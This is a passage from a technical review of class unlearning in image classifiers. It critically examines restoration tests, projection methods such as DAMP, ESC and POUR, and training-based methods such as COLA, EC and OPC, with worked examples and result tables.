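| UNSIR | 0.00 | 38.50 | 86.70 | 86.70 |
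| Fine-tuning | 46.90 | 45.90 | 51.30 | 94.00 |
| CF-k | 12.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 27.20 |
| Bad Teacher | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| EU-k | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Jang and colleagues infer that most methods leave the class features in place, that features from pretraining survive retraining, and that EU-k achieves deletion. The formula does not support these inferences.

### What the restoration formula measures

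With α = 10, the new value of a unit is 10o_j − 9u_j, so the intervention adds more to a unit the more unlearning reduced its activity. Suppose a bird unit has activity 2 in the original model. The formula sets it to 20 if unlearning reduced its activity to zero, and to 11 if unlearning halved it. If unlearning left the activity unchanged, the new value is 2 and the intervention does nothing.

A high restored accuracy therefore shows that the later layers of the unlearned model still respond to strong bird activity. It does not show that the unlearned encoder produces such activity, because the values come from the original model's response to the same image. Since the chosen units are active mainly on birds, the intervention in effect gives the later layers information about which images show birds.

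The test could also make the opposite error and count a class as deleted when its features are fully intact. Suppose a model hides birds by lowering one bias in the head. Its encoder is the original encoder, so o_j equals u_j for every unit, and the formula changes nothing. The head still suppresses the class, and restored accuracy stays at zero, apart from small effects of the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Jang and colleagues' criterion would therefore count the class as deleted. This is a deduction from the formula, and it assumes that the same autoencoder encodes both models. An auditor could check it in minutes by running the test on a bias-shifted model.

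EU-k may be an example of this error, because Goel and colleagues' procedure freezes everything before the last k layers. Jang and colleagues do not state how many layers they reset. If the reset began after layer 10, the activations at layers 8 to 10 are identical to the original model's, so there is nothing to restore. If it began earlier, the layers that receive the edited activations were retrained from random weights without any birds, so they could not have learned what the bird units mean. Either way, resetting the later layers can by itself produce a score of zero. The frozen layers are unchanged from the original model, and a probe there would still find the information about birds.

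The retrained model's score needs a different explanation. Its head was never trained on bird images, so it did not learn to connect bird units with the label "bird". Training on retain-class images affects the bird row of the head only by pushing it away from the features of those images. Amplifying the bird units tenfold might produce an activation vector that resembles none of the retain classes, and such a vector could score highest for "bird" by elimination. To test this, an auditor could amplify 20 units unrelated to birds by the same amount. If the retrained model still predicted "bird", the restored accuracy would be weak evidence of bird-specific information in the features.

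Jang and colleagues' conclusion about pretraining is probably true anyway. Gao and colleagues easily identified the forget class with a linear probe in a vision transformer retrained from ImageNet weights. But their probe used the retrained model's own features, whereas the restoration test supplies features from another model.

Restored accuracy also depends on which layer is edited. Jang and colleagues say class information concentrates in layers 8 and 9 on CIFAR-10, but restored accuracy for SalUn, fine-tuning and CF-k is highest at layer 10. The same trend appears on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where restored accuracy for Random Label rises from 4.30% at layer 8 to 99.76% at layer 10. A later edit passes through fewer layers, which could produce this trend wherever the class information is located.

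### Comparing restoration tests on one architecture

Dehghani and colleagues also audited ViT-B/16 models on CIFAR-10, so their results can be compared with those of Jang and colleagues. The table gives forget accuracy in percent after each test. The source-free results are averages over ten classes, and the autoencoder results are for the bird class at layer 10.

| Model | Source-free head update | Autoencoder restoration |
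|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 98.69 | 100.00 |
| SalUn | 77.29 | 96.30 |
| Bad Teacher | 97.21 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 12.35 | 99.40 |
| SCRUB | 7.10 | 100.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.71 | 94.00 |

The tests agree on Random Label and SalUn and give opposite results for the other four. The two groups trained their models separately, so some of the difference may come from training settings, but the formula also implies this kind of conflict. Changing only the head restores the class in the Bad Teacher model, so the model's frozen features must still separate that class from the others, if only by marking its images as unfamiliar. A restoration score of zero is therefore poor evidence of deletion. In the retrained model, by contrast, changing the head restores little, while inserting amplified activity from another model restores almost everything.

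Jang and colleagues caution that the units depend on the autoencoder's settings, and that other researchers have found sparse autoencoders can extract features even from randomly initialised networks. Jang and colleagues tested only vision transformers.

Reversing the test would answer the question more directly. The auditor passes the unlearned model's layer 8 activations, without amplification, through the original model's later layers and head. If the original layers recognise birds from these activations, the unlearned encoder must still be producing information about birds, because nothing else in the test supplies it. The auditor runs the retrained model's activations through the same layers as a baseline. If the original layers don't recognise birds, the result is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have rearranged the features into a form those layers cannot use. In that case,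 a new probe trained at layer 8 could still detect the class.

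## Removing class directions by projection

If an audit finds residual class information, an operator can try to remove it from the features with linear algebra. Projection methods look for the feature directions that carry the forget class, keep the parts shared with the retain classes, and remove the rest. Some skip the step that protects the retain classes. Projection methods need little or no training, so they are much faster than retraining.

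### Deleting one direction

Let q be a vector of length one. The number q · h(x) measures how far the features of x extend along q, and subtracting that part gives

h′(x) = h(x) − (q · h(x)) q = (I − qqᵀ) h(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Every input now has a value of zero along q, and its values along all directions perpendicular to q stay the same. An operator can get the same predictions by editing the next layer's weights instead, because

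W [(I − qqᵀ) h(x)] = [W (I − qqᵀ)] h(x)

The two versions give different probe results. Editing W doesn't change h(x), so if W is the head, a probe on h(x) scores as well as it does on the original model.

Suppose a network has three features and three classes, with means at (3, 0, 2) for airplanes, which are the forget class, (4, 0, 0) for birds and (0, 4, 0) for trucks. Airplanes and birds share the first feature, perhaps a response to wings, and only airplanes use the third. Weighted sums of the bird and truck means can reproduce any vector whose third entry is zero. That leaves (0, 0, 2) from the airplane mean, which scaled to unit length gives q = (0, 0, 1).

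The table compares this choice with two others. The last column uses the formula Φ(d/2σ) from the discussion of probes, with a spread σ of 0.5 in each class.

| Direction removed | Airplane mean | Bird mean | Distance between them | Best linear accuracy, airplanes against birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 99% |
| Part not shared with retain classes | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 84% |
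| Whole airplane mean | (0, 0, 0) | (1.23, 0, −1.85) | 2.22 | 99% |
| Airplane mean minus bird mean | (3.2, 0, 1.6) | (3.2, 0, 1.6) | 0 | 50% |

Removing the unshared part doesn't change the representations of birds and trucks. A head that chooses the nearest of the old class means then labels most airplanes as birds, but a new classifier can still separate airplanes from birds with 84% accuracy because airplane images activate the first feature less strongly than bird images do.

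Removing the whole airplane mean works worse than removing the difference between the airplane and bird means. It shortens the bird mean by almost half and moves the airplanes to the origin, where they are as far from the birds as before. Only removing the difference makes the two means coincide.

### DAMP

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, remove the unshared part at several depths. Their method, DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection), works as follows:

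1. Divide the network into five stages. In a ResNet-18, these are the first convolution and the four groups of blocks after it. At each stage, take the vector z(x) that enters the next layer with weights.
2. Average z(x) over the training images of each class to get the class means. All means come from the original model.
3. Put the retain means side by side in a matrix R and compute the residual d = μ_k − R R⁺ μ_k for forget class k. R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, and R R⁺ μ_k is the closest that any weighted sum of retain means can come to μ_k.
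4. Scale d to length one. With several forget classes, do this for each and convert the results into perpendicular unit vectors with the same span (a QR decomposition). These vectors are the columns of Q.
5. Replace the next layer's weights W with W′ = W(I − αQQᵀ), and leave its biases alone.

The edit strength α depends on the stage ℓ and on a, the held-out accuracy of a linear probe that separates forget-class from retain-class images at that stage:

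α = max(0, 2a − 1) · ℓ/5

A probe accuracy of 90% at the third stage gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Early layers get weak edits because they mostly detect edges and textures that all classes share.

The edit multiplies the signal along Q by 1 − α. At the fourth stage α is at most 0.8, so at least a fifth of that signal still reaches the next layer. For any α below 1, the matrix I − αQQᵀ is invertible, so the edit weakens the class information without destroying it. A probe can partly compensate with larger weights.

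DAMP edits the head most strongly, because the head's input is the vector that leaves the fifth stage. A probe on that vector can detect only the edits to earlier layers. Hatami and colleagues point out that, unlike several other methods, DAMP does not shift the forget class's bias, but the head may still contribute because its weights have changed.

### Results for DAMP

The table gives retain accuracy in percent for part of the comparison. Forget accuracy was zero in every case for both DAMP and logit masking, which ignores the forget class's score when the model makes a prediction. CNN-5 is a small network with five convolutional layers.

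| Network, dataset and classes removed | Original | Retrained | Logit masking | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, one | 84.80 | 85.96 | 86.82 | 86.20 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, two | 84.61 | 87.96 | 89.36 | 83.92 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, one | 59.65 | 59.05 | 59.76 | 59.34 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, ten | 53.34 | 53.15 | 53.45 | 52.12 |
| CNN-5, Tiny-ImageNet, one | 54.92 | 54.85 | 54.97 | 50.38 |
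| CNN-5, Tiny-ImageNet, ten | 54.78 | 54.69 | 54.92 | 34.68 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny-ImageNet, one | 37.60 | 37.57 | 37.66 | 37.51 |

Logit masking has higher retain accuracy than DAMP in every row, without changing the network. These accuracies are therefore not evidence that DAMP changed the features.

The evidence about features comes from a measure called selectivity. Hatami and colleagues' supplement defines it for each layer as

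selectivity = (AUC_o − AUC_u) − (A_o − A_u)

where o is the original model and u the unlearned one. AUC is the probability that a forget-against-rest probe ranks a random forget-class image above a random retain-class image, and A is the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the retain classes alone. If AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and retain accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, selectivity is 19 − 2 = 17 points.

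Existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity when removing cats and dogs from a CNN-5 trained on CIFAR-10. DAMP's selectivity was substantially higher and closer to the retrained network's. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, which removed frogs, the similarities between images in the deepest layer were also closer to the retrained network's after DAMP than after the other methods. These results are better evidence than the accuracies that the features changed, although they cover a small network and few classes. Selectivity measures distance from the original model, so a high value can also indicate over-forgetting. An auditor should compare it with the retrained model's value at the same layer.

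According to the supplement, Hatami and colleagues raised α by hand in some experiments, although DAMP is described as free of tunable settings. For the vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 to every value, which puts the factor 1 − α between −2 and −3. The zero forget accuracy in that row of the table therefore comes from an edit that reverses the signal along Q and at least doubles it, not from a projection. Gradient ascent can similarly flip the forget class's weight vector.

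DAMP's largest losses may occur because the network has fewer features than retain classes. The head of the CNN-5 receives 128 features, while Tiny-ImageNet has 190 or more retain classes. The means of that many classes normally span all 128 dimensions, so the residual d is zero apart from rounding error, and the last stage has no unshared direction to remove. The method skips residuals shorter than 10⁻⁸, but rounding error can exceed that threshold, and the edit would then remove an arbitrary direction. Checking the length of d before the edit would show whether this happened, and the same check is useful for any network with fewer features than retain classes.

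### Singular value decomposition and ESC

A class mean is a single vector, but the features of a class also vary around it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds several directions at once. Put the features of the forget set side by side in a matrix Z and factor it as

Z = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the features' total squared length they account for. With access to the whole training set, Kodge, Saha and Roy's *Deep Unlearning* (2024) uses SVD to find class-specific directions and suppresses those that distinguish the forget class. The SVD method in Gao and colleagues' comparison suppressed a single CIFAR-10 class but failed on ten CIFAR-100 classes.

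Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC*, use only the forget set. Their method, Erasing Space Concept, discards the first p percent of the columns of U and projects the features onto the remaining columns, U_P:

h′(x) = U_P U_Pᵀ h(x)

ESC does not subtract what the retain classes share. This matters because the classes in the example overlapped, with a cosine above 0.5 between the features of any two. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, raising p from 1.7 to 50 lowered a combined score for forgetting and retention under a linear probe from 95.70 to 74.05.

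A trained variant, ESC-T, removes single entries of U instead of whole columns. It multiplies U elementwise by a mask whose entries all start at 1, and trains the mask by gradient ascent on the forget-set images that the model still labels correctly. Training stops when no such images are left or after a fixed number of steps. Mask entries above a threshold then become 1, and the rest become 0. The masked columns are generally no longer perpendicular, so the result is not an exact projection.

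Lee and colleagues also set a different goal, knowledge deletion, in which the model loses all ability to use the forget class, even where a retrained model would keep some. The reason is that a person who asks for removal may not care whether the model recognises them because of their own photographs or because of what it learned from other people's. They still use the retrained model as the reference for membership inference.

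The table gives the percent accuracy of linear probes on test images, with the forget classes before the retain classes. Each experiment removed a tenth of the classes. All-CNN uses only convolutions. The other two networks started from ImageNet weights, including when they were retrained.

| Model | CIFAR-10, All-CNN | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.40 / 85.96 | 69.40 / 70.54 | 90.50 / 88.57 |
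| Retrained | 44.40 / 84.38 | 57.80 / 73.10 | 63.30 / 82.79 |
| ESC | 8.23 / 86.56 | 0.59 / 65.74 | 0.20 / 88.88 |
| ESC-T | 25.07 / 86.12 | 8.05 / 71.86 | 0.87 / 88.81 |

(Lee and colleagues list 87.80 for the retrained CIFAR-100 model, but the harmonic mean beside it fits only 57.80.)

ESC scores 36 to 63 points below the retrained model. This is a success if the goal is knowledge deletion, but it is severe over-forgetting if the goal is to match retraining, and it makes the model easy to tell apart from one that never trained on the class.

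ESC's scores on the first two datasets are also below chance, which is a reason to check the probe. Projection shortens the feature vectors of the forget class. When a linear probe trains by gradient descent, each image changes the weights in proportion to its features, so very short vectors barely affect the weights. The probe then has to learn the class mostly through its bias, which can take a long time. An auditor should repeat the test with standardised features and longer training, and also compare feature-vector lengths. If forget-class vectors are much shorter than the others, a threshold on length identifies the class, although a linear probe might miss it.

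ESC also leaves the encoder frozen and applies the projection to its output. Anyone with the model's files can take the features before the projection, and a probe on those would score the same as on the original model. They can also recover the removed directions from the matrix U_P U_Pᵀ, because it maps the main directions of the forget class to zero. The projection therefore protects the class only from people who receive just the projected features or the predictions.

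### POUR and its optimality claim

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, remove one direction, the forget class's own row of the head:

P = I − w_k w_kᵀ / ‖w_k‖²

POUR-P applies the projection P between the encoder and the head. If the head's weights are unavailable, it uses the average feature vector of the forget set in place of w_k.

The argument for this choice is based on neural collapse, in which the centred class means are equally long and evenly spread. With four classes, they form a tetrahedron, and the cosine between any two is −1/3. Removing the direction of one mean flattens the other three into an equilateral triangle with cosines of −1/2, as in a collapsed network with three classes. Le and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of classes.

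According to their theorem, choosing the nearest projected mean is then Bayes-optimal for the retain classes, which means that no other rule makes fewer errors on average. They also claim that the features of the forget class shrink to the origin as the spread within classes goes to zero, so all retain scores become zero and the model gives every retain class the same probability. Le and colleagues call this complete forgetting.

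The theorem assumes that

- training continued well past the point of near-zero training error,
- the network has more capacity than the task needs and at least C − 1 features for C classes,
- the loss is cross-entropy with weight decay,
- all classes are equally large, and
- the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud around its mean, with the same spread for every class.

Le and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by saying that large datasets satisfy it by the law of large numbers, but that law concerns averages and does not make a distribution Gaussian. They also check for collapse by comparing the average angle between the head's rows with the ideal angle. This test is weak because any set of equally long rows that add up to zero has the ideal average cosine, however unevenly the rows are spread.

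Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't distinguish POUR-P from deleting the forget class's row. In a collapsed network, w_i is κ times the unit vector v_i for some constant κ, and the score of retain class i after projection is

w_i · P h(x) = w_i · h(x) + (κ/(C − 1)) v_k · h(x)

The last term is the same for every retain class, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The probabilities over the retain classes are exactly those of logit masking. Masking therefore has the same optimal error rate on the retain classes and gives the same uniform predictions on the forget class. POUR-P changes the vectors that enter the head, but neither property depends on that change.

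On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, POUR-P had 94.97% retain accuracy and zero forget accuracy. A membership attack on the features succeeded 56.67% of the time, compared with 56.70% for the original model. Le and colleagues note that POUR-P leaves the encoder's features unchanged, and they omit feature similarity scores for it.

They also present heat maps for the PathMNIST tissue images, in which the signal for fat tissue disappears after POUR-P. They take this to mean that unlearning reached the pretrained encoder. The maps are made with Grad-CAM, which weights the encoder's responses by the gradient of the class score. P makes that score constant, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank regardless of what the encoder has kept.

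### Why a probe still finds the class

In the independent comparison by Yong and colleagues, POUR-P had the highest forget probe accuracy of the seven unlearning methods, at 83.38%. POUR-P does not change the encoder, so a probe on the unprojected features should have scored about the same as the 98.20% measured on the original model. The 15-point drop suggests that the probe received the projected features and could still usually identify the class from them.

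This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the outputs of the existing head. A new classifier can recognize the forget class by its position at the origin, because no retain class is there. In a collapsed network with three classes, removing the forget class's direction leaves the class means on a line, with the retain classes at −0.87 and 0.87 and the forget class at 0. A linear probe trained on all three classes can still identify the forget class, since the nearest-mean rule assigns it everything between −0.43 and 0.43.

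With ten classes, the distance from the forget mean to each retain mean falls by about a third, from 1.49 to 0.99 times the length of a class mean. The forget class becomes easier to decode as the clusters tighten, so a new all-class probe makes no errors in the same limit in which Le and colleagues prove complete forgetting.

In real networks, class information also remains because the row w_k is only roughly parallel to the forget class's mean. If the angle between them is 10 degrees, 17% of the mean's length remains after the projection.

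POUR-D attempts to move the change into the encoder. It trains the encoder on the forget set so that its features match the projected features of the original model:

loss = ‖h_u(x) − P h_o(x)‖²

where h_u is the encoder in training and h_o is the original. A perfect match would reproduce POUR-P's features for the forget class, including their position near the origin. This fits Yong and colleagues' probe results, where POUR-D scored lower than POUR-P but still well above the retrained model.

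By Le and colleagues' own measure, too, POUR-D brought the features little or no closer to those of a retrained model. Their Representation Unlearning Score combines the similarity to a retrained model on the forget set and on the retain set, with 1 as the best value. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D scored 0.47, the original model 0.42 and plain fine-tuning 0.76. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.65, below the original model's 0.68. POUR-D had the best score among methods that use only the forget set, a restriction that applies when the operator no longer has the retain data.

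### Limits of linear removal

A projection can merge the forget class with one retain class by removing the difference between their means, as in the last row of the airplane example. It cannot merge the forget class with every retain class and still keep the retain classes apart, because if the airplane mean coincides with both the bird mean and the truck mean, the bird and truck means also coincide. A weaker target is to move the forget mean to the average of the retain means. A forget-against-rest probe may then fail, but an all-class probe can still identify the forget class in the middle of the retain classes, as it does after POUR-P.

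Removing a class can also worsen performance on retain classes that share directions with it. Le and colleagues applied POUR to a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. Removing bicycles lowered the average overlap for the retain classes by 1.4 points, while removing dogs lowered it by 6.3 and removing cats by 7.4. The drops for dogs and cats were probably larger because animals share many feature directions.

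Two classes with the same mean can differ in spread. Suppose that forget-class and retain-class images are equally common and both average zero along some feature, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The best single threshold labels 62% of the images correctly, while a rule that assigns values far from zero on either side to the forget class labels 74% correctly. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that DAMP treats a class as little more than its mean, and that this may fail for classes with several clusters or an uneven spread. They suggest estimating a whole subspace for each class. Removing that subspace would eliminate more of the difference in spread, but each additional direction is more likely to be one needed to recognize a retain class.

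ESC and POUR-P project only the final features and leave every earlier layer unchanged, so a probe on those layers gives the same result as on the original model. DAMP also edits earlier layers, but with a strength of at most 0.2 at the first stage and 0.4 at the second. An auditor should therefore probe the features before and after any projection, as well as at the last few blocks, and compare the results with the retrained model's scores at the same points.

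## Training the features to lose the class

An operator can train the encoder so that forget-class images no longer have a region of their own, instead of projecting the features after they leave the encoder. The methods differ mainly in where they move those images. A new probe will fail only if the images end up among the retain classes' features, because it can still find them if they move together to an empty region.

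### Why ordinary losses change the features so little

Most unlearning methods train the whole network with a loss on its output. For an image with features h, let t_c be the target share of class c and p_c the probability the model gives it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

∂L/∂h = Σ_c (p_c − t_c) w_c

This gradient disappears once the probabilities match the targets, even if changes to the head alone produced the match, and the encoder then receives no further updates from it. The gradient is also a weighted sum of the head's rows, so it does not directly remove class information in the head's null space, the feature directions that do not affect the scores.

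Restricting which weights can change does not remove the class from the features. Habbati and colleagues conclude that gradient concentration, rather than weight saliency, explains how class unlearning changes features. Their comparison of SalUn's mask with a random mask and no mask, described earlier, supports the part of this conclusion about saliency. Freezing the head and the last block did not remove the class either. To remove it, a method needs a loss or a head that penalises the class's separation in the features.

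### Class-mean heads

Gao and colleagues replace the trainable head with one that they compute from the features:

1. Average the features of each class's training images, including the forget class.
2. Subtract the global mean from each class mean and scale the result to length one. These vectors are the rows of the head.
3. Freeze the head and train the encoder for one epoch with the loss of an existing method, such as Random Label or UNSIR.
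4. Recompute the head and repeat.

Each update points the forget class's row back toward its class mean, so the row cannot turn away. Moving the whole cluster should not hide the class for long, because the row follows the cluster. In the earlier frozen-head example, the encoder hid the forget class by moving it from (4, 1) to (2, 3), while the retain class stayed at (1, 4). A nearest-mean head recomputed from the new positions would recognise both classes again. The encoder therefore has to scatter the forget class or merge it with others.

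This reasoning holds only if the head centres the features as well as the class means, but the published pseudocode centres only the means. In the example, centring only the means would make the forget class's row proportional to (1, −1) and the retain row proportional to (−1, 1), so a point at (2, 3) would still receive the retain label. The trained networks do not seem to have relied on this loophole, since for one CIFAR-10 class their output forget accuracy was within four points of their nearest-mean accuracy, which does not depend on the head.

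The table gives test accuracies in percent for one CIFAR-10 class.

| Method | Forget probe, ordinary head | Forget probe, class-mean head | Output forget accuracy, class-mean head | Output retain accuracy, class-mean head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
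| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

UNSIR gives the clearest evidence that the class-mean head matters. Gao and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs with both heads, and forget probe accuracy was 54 points lower with the class-mean head, with almost no change in retain accuracy. They also kept the settings the same for NegGrad+, but its probe accuracy did not fall. For Random Label, SalUn and SCRUB, Gao and colleagues raised the learning rate 20 to 50 times when they introduced the class-mean head, so the head may not explain the whole drop.

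Gao and colleagues write that methods with the class-mean head consistently have much lower forget probe accuracy than the retrained model. But in their own results for five methods in six settings, 11 of the 30 scores are higher than the retrained model's. Two of these are for Random Label and SalUn on one CIFAR-10 class, where the retrained model scores 77.35%. The other nine come from removing several classes at once. When 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are removed, every method except UNSIR scores higher than the retrained model.

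UNSIR scores below the retrained model in all six settings. For one CIFAR-10 class the difference is 46 points, which is severe over-forgetting if the goal is to match retraining.

The model also still recognises some forget-class images. An operator could mask the forget class's score after training so that the model never predicts that class. With UNSIR, the forget probe accuracy would remain 31.16%, although Gao and colleagues did not test UNSIR with masking.

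### Collapsing the retain classes

Jeon and colleagues designed COLA (Collapse and Align) to remove class information without using the forget set. Its collapse phase trains the encoder on the retain set with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For image i the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

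Here z_i is the encoder's output for image i, P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, and a runs over all other images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. In the align phase, COLA replaces the head with a randomly initialised one and trains the whole network on the retain set with cross-entropy.

Jeon and colleagues expect that shrinking the retain clusters will force the forget-class features into them. However, the loss contains no term for the forget class, so its features move only because its images pass through the same weights. Airplane features could end up inside the bird cluster, but they could also form a separate group between birds and ships, where a new probe would detect them.

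COLA's IDI was 0.010 after unlearning one CIFAR-10 class and 0.040 after unlearning five ImageNet-1K classes. In both cases, this was closer to the retrained model's IDI of 0 than any other method compared. With a new head trained on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, COLA's forget accuracy was also low and similar to the retrained model's.

Jeon and colleagues introduced COLA and IDI in the same paper, and IDI results influenced COLA's design. They chose the learning rate and number of epochs by output accuracy rather than IDI, which lowers the risk that they tuned COLA to score well on IDI. The result still needs independent confirmation.

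*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports much worse scores for COLA when more classes are removed from a ResNet-50. COLA's IDI was 0.867 for 100 ImageNet-1K classes and 0.744 for ten CIFAR-100 classes, although its output forget accuracy was zero in both cases. These are absolute IDI values, so they do not distinguish residual information from over-forgetting. Residual information is more likely, because COLA's features were slightly more similar to the original model's than the retrained model's features were. More forget classes could be harder to absorb into the retain clusters, but the two research teams' training settings may also differ. Either way, COLA's near-zero IDI for one or five classes does not establish that it works for larger numbers of classes.

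### Supervising several depths

*Erase at the Core* also proposes a method, EC, which trains several layers to lose the class. EC extends Lee, Zhang and colleagues' method in *Contrastive Unlearning*, which moves forget-set features towards retain-set features at a single layer.

EC attaches auxiliary networks to the first three stages of a ResNet-50 and uses the final features directly. At each depth, it scales the resulting vector to length one, giving an embedding z. The unlearning loss is

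L_CU = −(1/τ) · average of z_i · z_j over all forget images i and retain images j

EC adds cross-entropy on the retain set at every depth so that the network keeps recognising the retained classes. Later depths count more, with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The auxiliary networks are not part of the final model.

Because averaging and the dot product are both linear, the unlearning loss simplifies to

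L_CU = −(1/τ) · z̄_f · z̄_r

where z̄_f and z̄_r are the average forget and retain embeddings. For given retain embeddings, the loss is lowest when every forget embedding points in the direction of the retain average. Nothing in it moves an airplane into the bird cluster in particular. On its own, the loss would gather the whole forget class in one direction, possibly in a gap between the retain classes, and an all-class probe could then identify it. The other loss terms and the shared weights also affect the outcome, so only a measurement can show whether this happens.

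The table gives results for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-1K classes. Every model except the original has zero forget accuracy on test images. CKA here measures how similar a model's forget-class features are to the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Retain test accuracy | IDI, absolute value | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.47 | 1.000 | 100 |
| Retrained | 77.62 | 0.000 | 86.19 |
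| COLA | 73.77 | 0.867 | 89.28 |
| Contrastive Unlearning | 75.49 | 0.403 | 69.52 |
| EC | 73.84 | 0.051 | 38.68 |

EC's IDI is close to the retrained model's, but EC loses almost four points of retain accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from training at several depths, since IDI rose to 0.205 when cross-entropy was removed from the intermediate ones. Removing the auxiliary networks and applying the losses directly to the encoder's layers gave an IDI of −0.233, which indicates over-forgetting. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, EC's IDI was 0.291 for ten classes. On ImageNet-1K, adding EC's multi-layer training to COLA lowered COLA's IDI only from 0.867 to 0.846.

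Lee, Kim and Kim count a lower CKA with the original model as better, and EC does very well by that standard. But the retrained model's CKA is 86.19, so EC changed the features much more than retraining did. EC's low CKA is therefore not evidence that its features better match those of a model that never saw the classes.

The overall score has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of nine measures, one of which is 100 minus CKA. EC scores highest, at 85.75. By the same formula, the retrained model would score about 57, below SalUn's 59.63, even though SalUn's retain test accuracy fell to 35.89% in this experiment. The score is therefore unsuitable for choosing a method that should match retraining, since it ranks a badly damaged network above the retrained model.

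IDI is more informative here because computing it involves training new models on the features. The main comparison does not include a linear probe, so it does not show how many forget-class images a new linear head would recognise.

### Contracting the class to one point

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, set a stricter goal than matching retraining. They want the features to contain no information about the forget set. Their method, One-Point Contraction, trains the network with the loss

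L = average cross-entropy on the retain set + average of ‖m(x)‖ on the forget set

where m(x) is the vector of class scores. The second term pushes these scores towards zero, which makes all classes equally likely. The theory puts a limit on how confident the model can then be. If ‖m(x)‖ is at most r and there are C classes, the entropy of the predicted probabilities is greater than

log( 1 + (C − 1) exp( −r √(C/(C − 1)) ) )

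As r approaches zero, this bound approaches log C, the maximum possible entropy. For ten classes and r = 1, the minimum entropy is exactly 2.22 nats out of a possible 2.30, and no class can have a probability above 24%.

The theorem describes the outputs, and the argument for extending it to the features is weaker. Jung and colleagues argue that contracting either the outputs or the features should work because the head can lengthen a vector only by a limited factor. That shows that short feature vectors produce small scores, but not that small scores require short feature vectors. Features in the head's null space can be long, and different for each class, while every score is zero. The penalty may contract the features in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

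Even complete contraction can leave a single class easy to separate. In a ResNet, each final feature is an average of activations that are never negative, so the origin is a corner of the feature space. Suppose two retain classes have means at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and every forget-class image lands near (0.1, 0.1). The two features sum to about 4 for retain images and 0.2 for forget images, so a threshold of 2 separates them. A linear probe with a bias term can learn this threshold.

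The recovery tests in *OPC* use linear maps instead of such a probe. One test fits a matrix W by least squares so that W h(x) is close to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Another maps the unlearned features back to the original model's features and passes the result to the original head. As written, neither map has a bias term, so both send the origin to zero. The new head therefore cannot give the forget class a high score at the origin. For CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues also normalised the features before fitting the new head. If they scaled each vector to length one, they removed the difference in length that would identify the class.

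They removed airplanes, automobiles and birds together from a ResNet-18 and report that mapping the features back recovered about 30% accuracy on these classes, which they describe as chance. Guessing at random among all ten classes would give 10%, whereas guessing among the three forget classes would give 33%. The mapped features may therefore have shown that an image belonged to one of the three classes without showing which one. However, predicting the same forget class every time would also give 33%, so the accuracy alone does not establish this.

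Jung and colleagues conclude that contraction removes linear separability. In their August 2026 revision, titled *One-Point Contraction*, they put more emphasis on making forget-set features indistinguishable from one another. They also write that forgotten inputs land in a region the network treats as unfamiliar, and that the method decouples forget features from retain features. By this description, the forget features resemble one another but differ from those of the retain classes, so if the forget set contains only one class, recognising the group identifies the class.

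Other evidence in the two versions has similar limits. CKA between the original and unlearned features of the forget set was 0.10, compared with 0.54 for the retrained model, but CKA ignores the position of the forget class as a whole. The revision also reports resistance to relearning, but short feature vectors slow relearning by themselves, so contraction could produce this resistance even if the class were easy to separate.

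Jung and colleagues also tried to reconstruct forgotten images from gradients, giving the attacker the true gradient for each image. The attack failed on their model but worked on nearly all the others, including the retrained one. The retrained model never trained on those images, so a successful reconstruction is not evidence that a model retained them.

A fairer test would remove a single class and train an ordinary probe with a bias term on the raw features. It would also compare the lengths of feature vectors from the forgotten and retained classes, in both the unlearned and retrained models. Jung and colleagues found that a retrained model produces shorter feature vectors for classes left out of its training, so a moderate difference in length does not count as residual information.

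### Training against a discriminator

Sepahvand and colleagues, in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (2025), take an adversarial approach. In this kind of training, an auxiliary classifier called a discriminator tries to tell two groups of images apart from their features, while the encoder learns to make that harder. The discriminator minimises its own loss L_disc, and the encoder and head minimise

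L_retain − λ L_disc

where L_retain is the cross-entropy on the retain set and λ sets the balance. Unlike a loss on the output, this one acts on the features whatever the head does.

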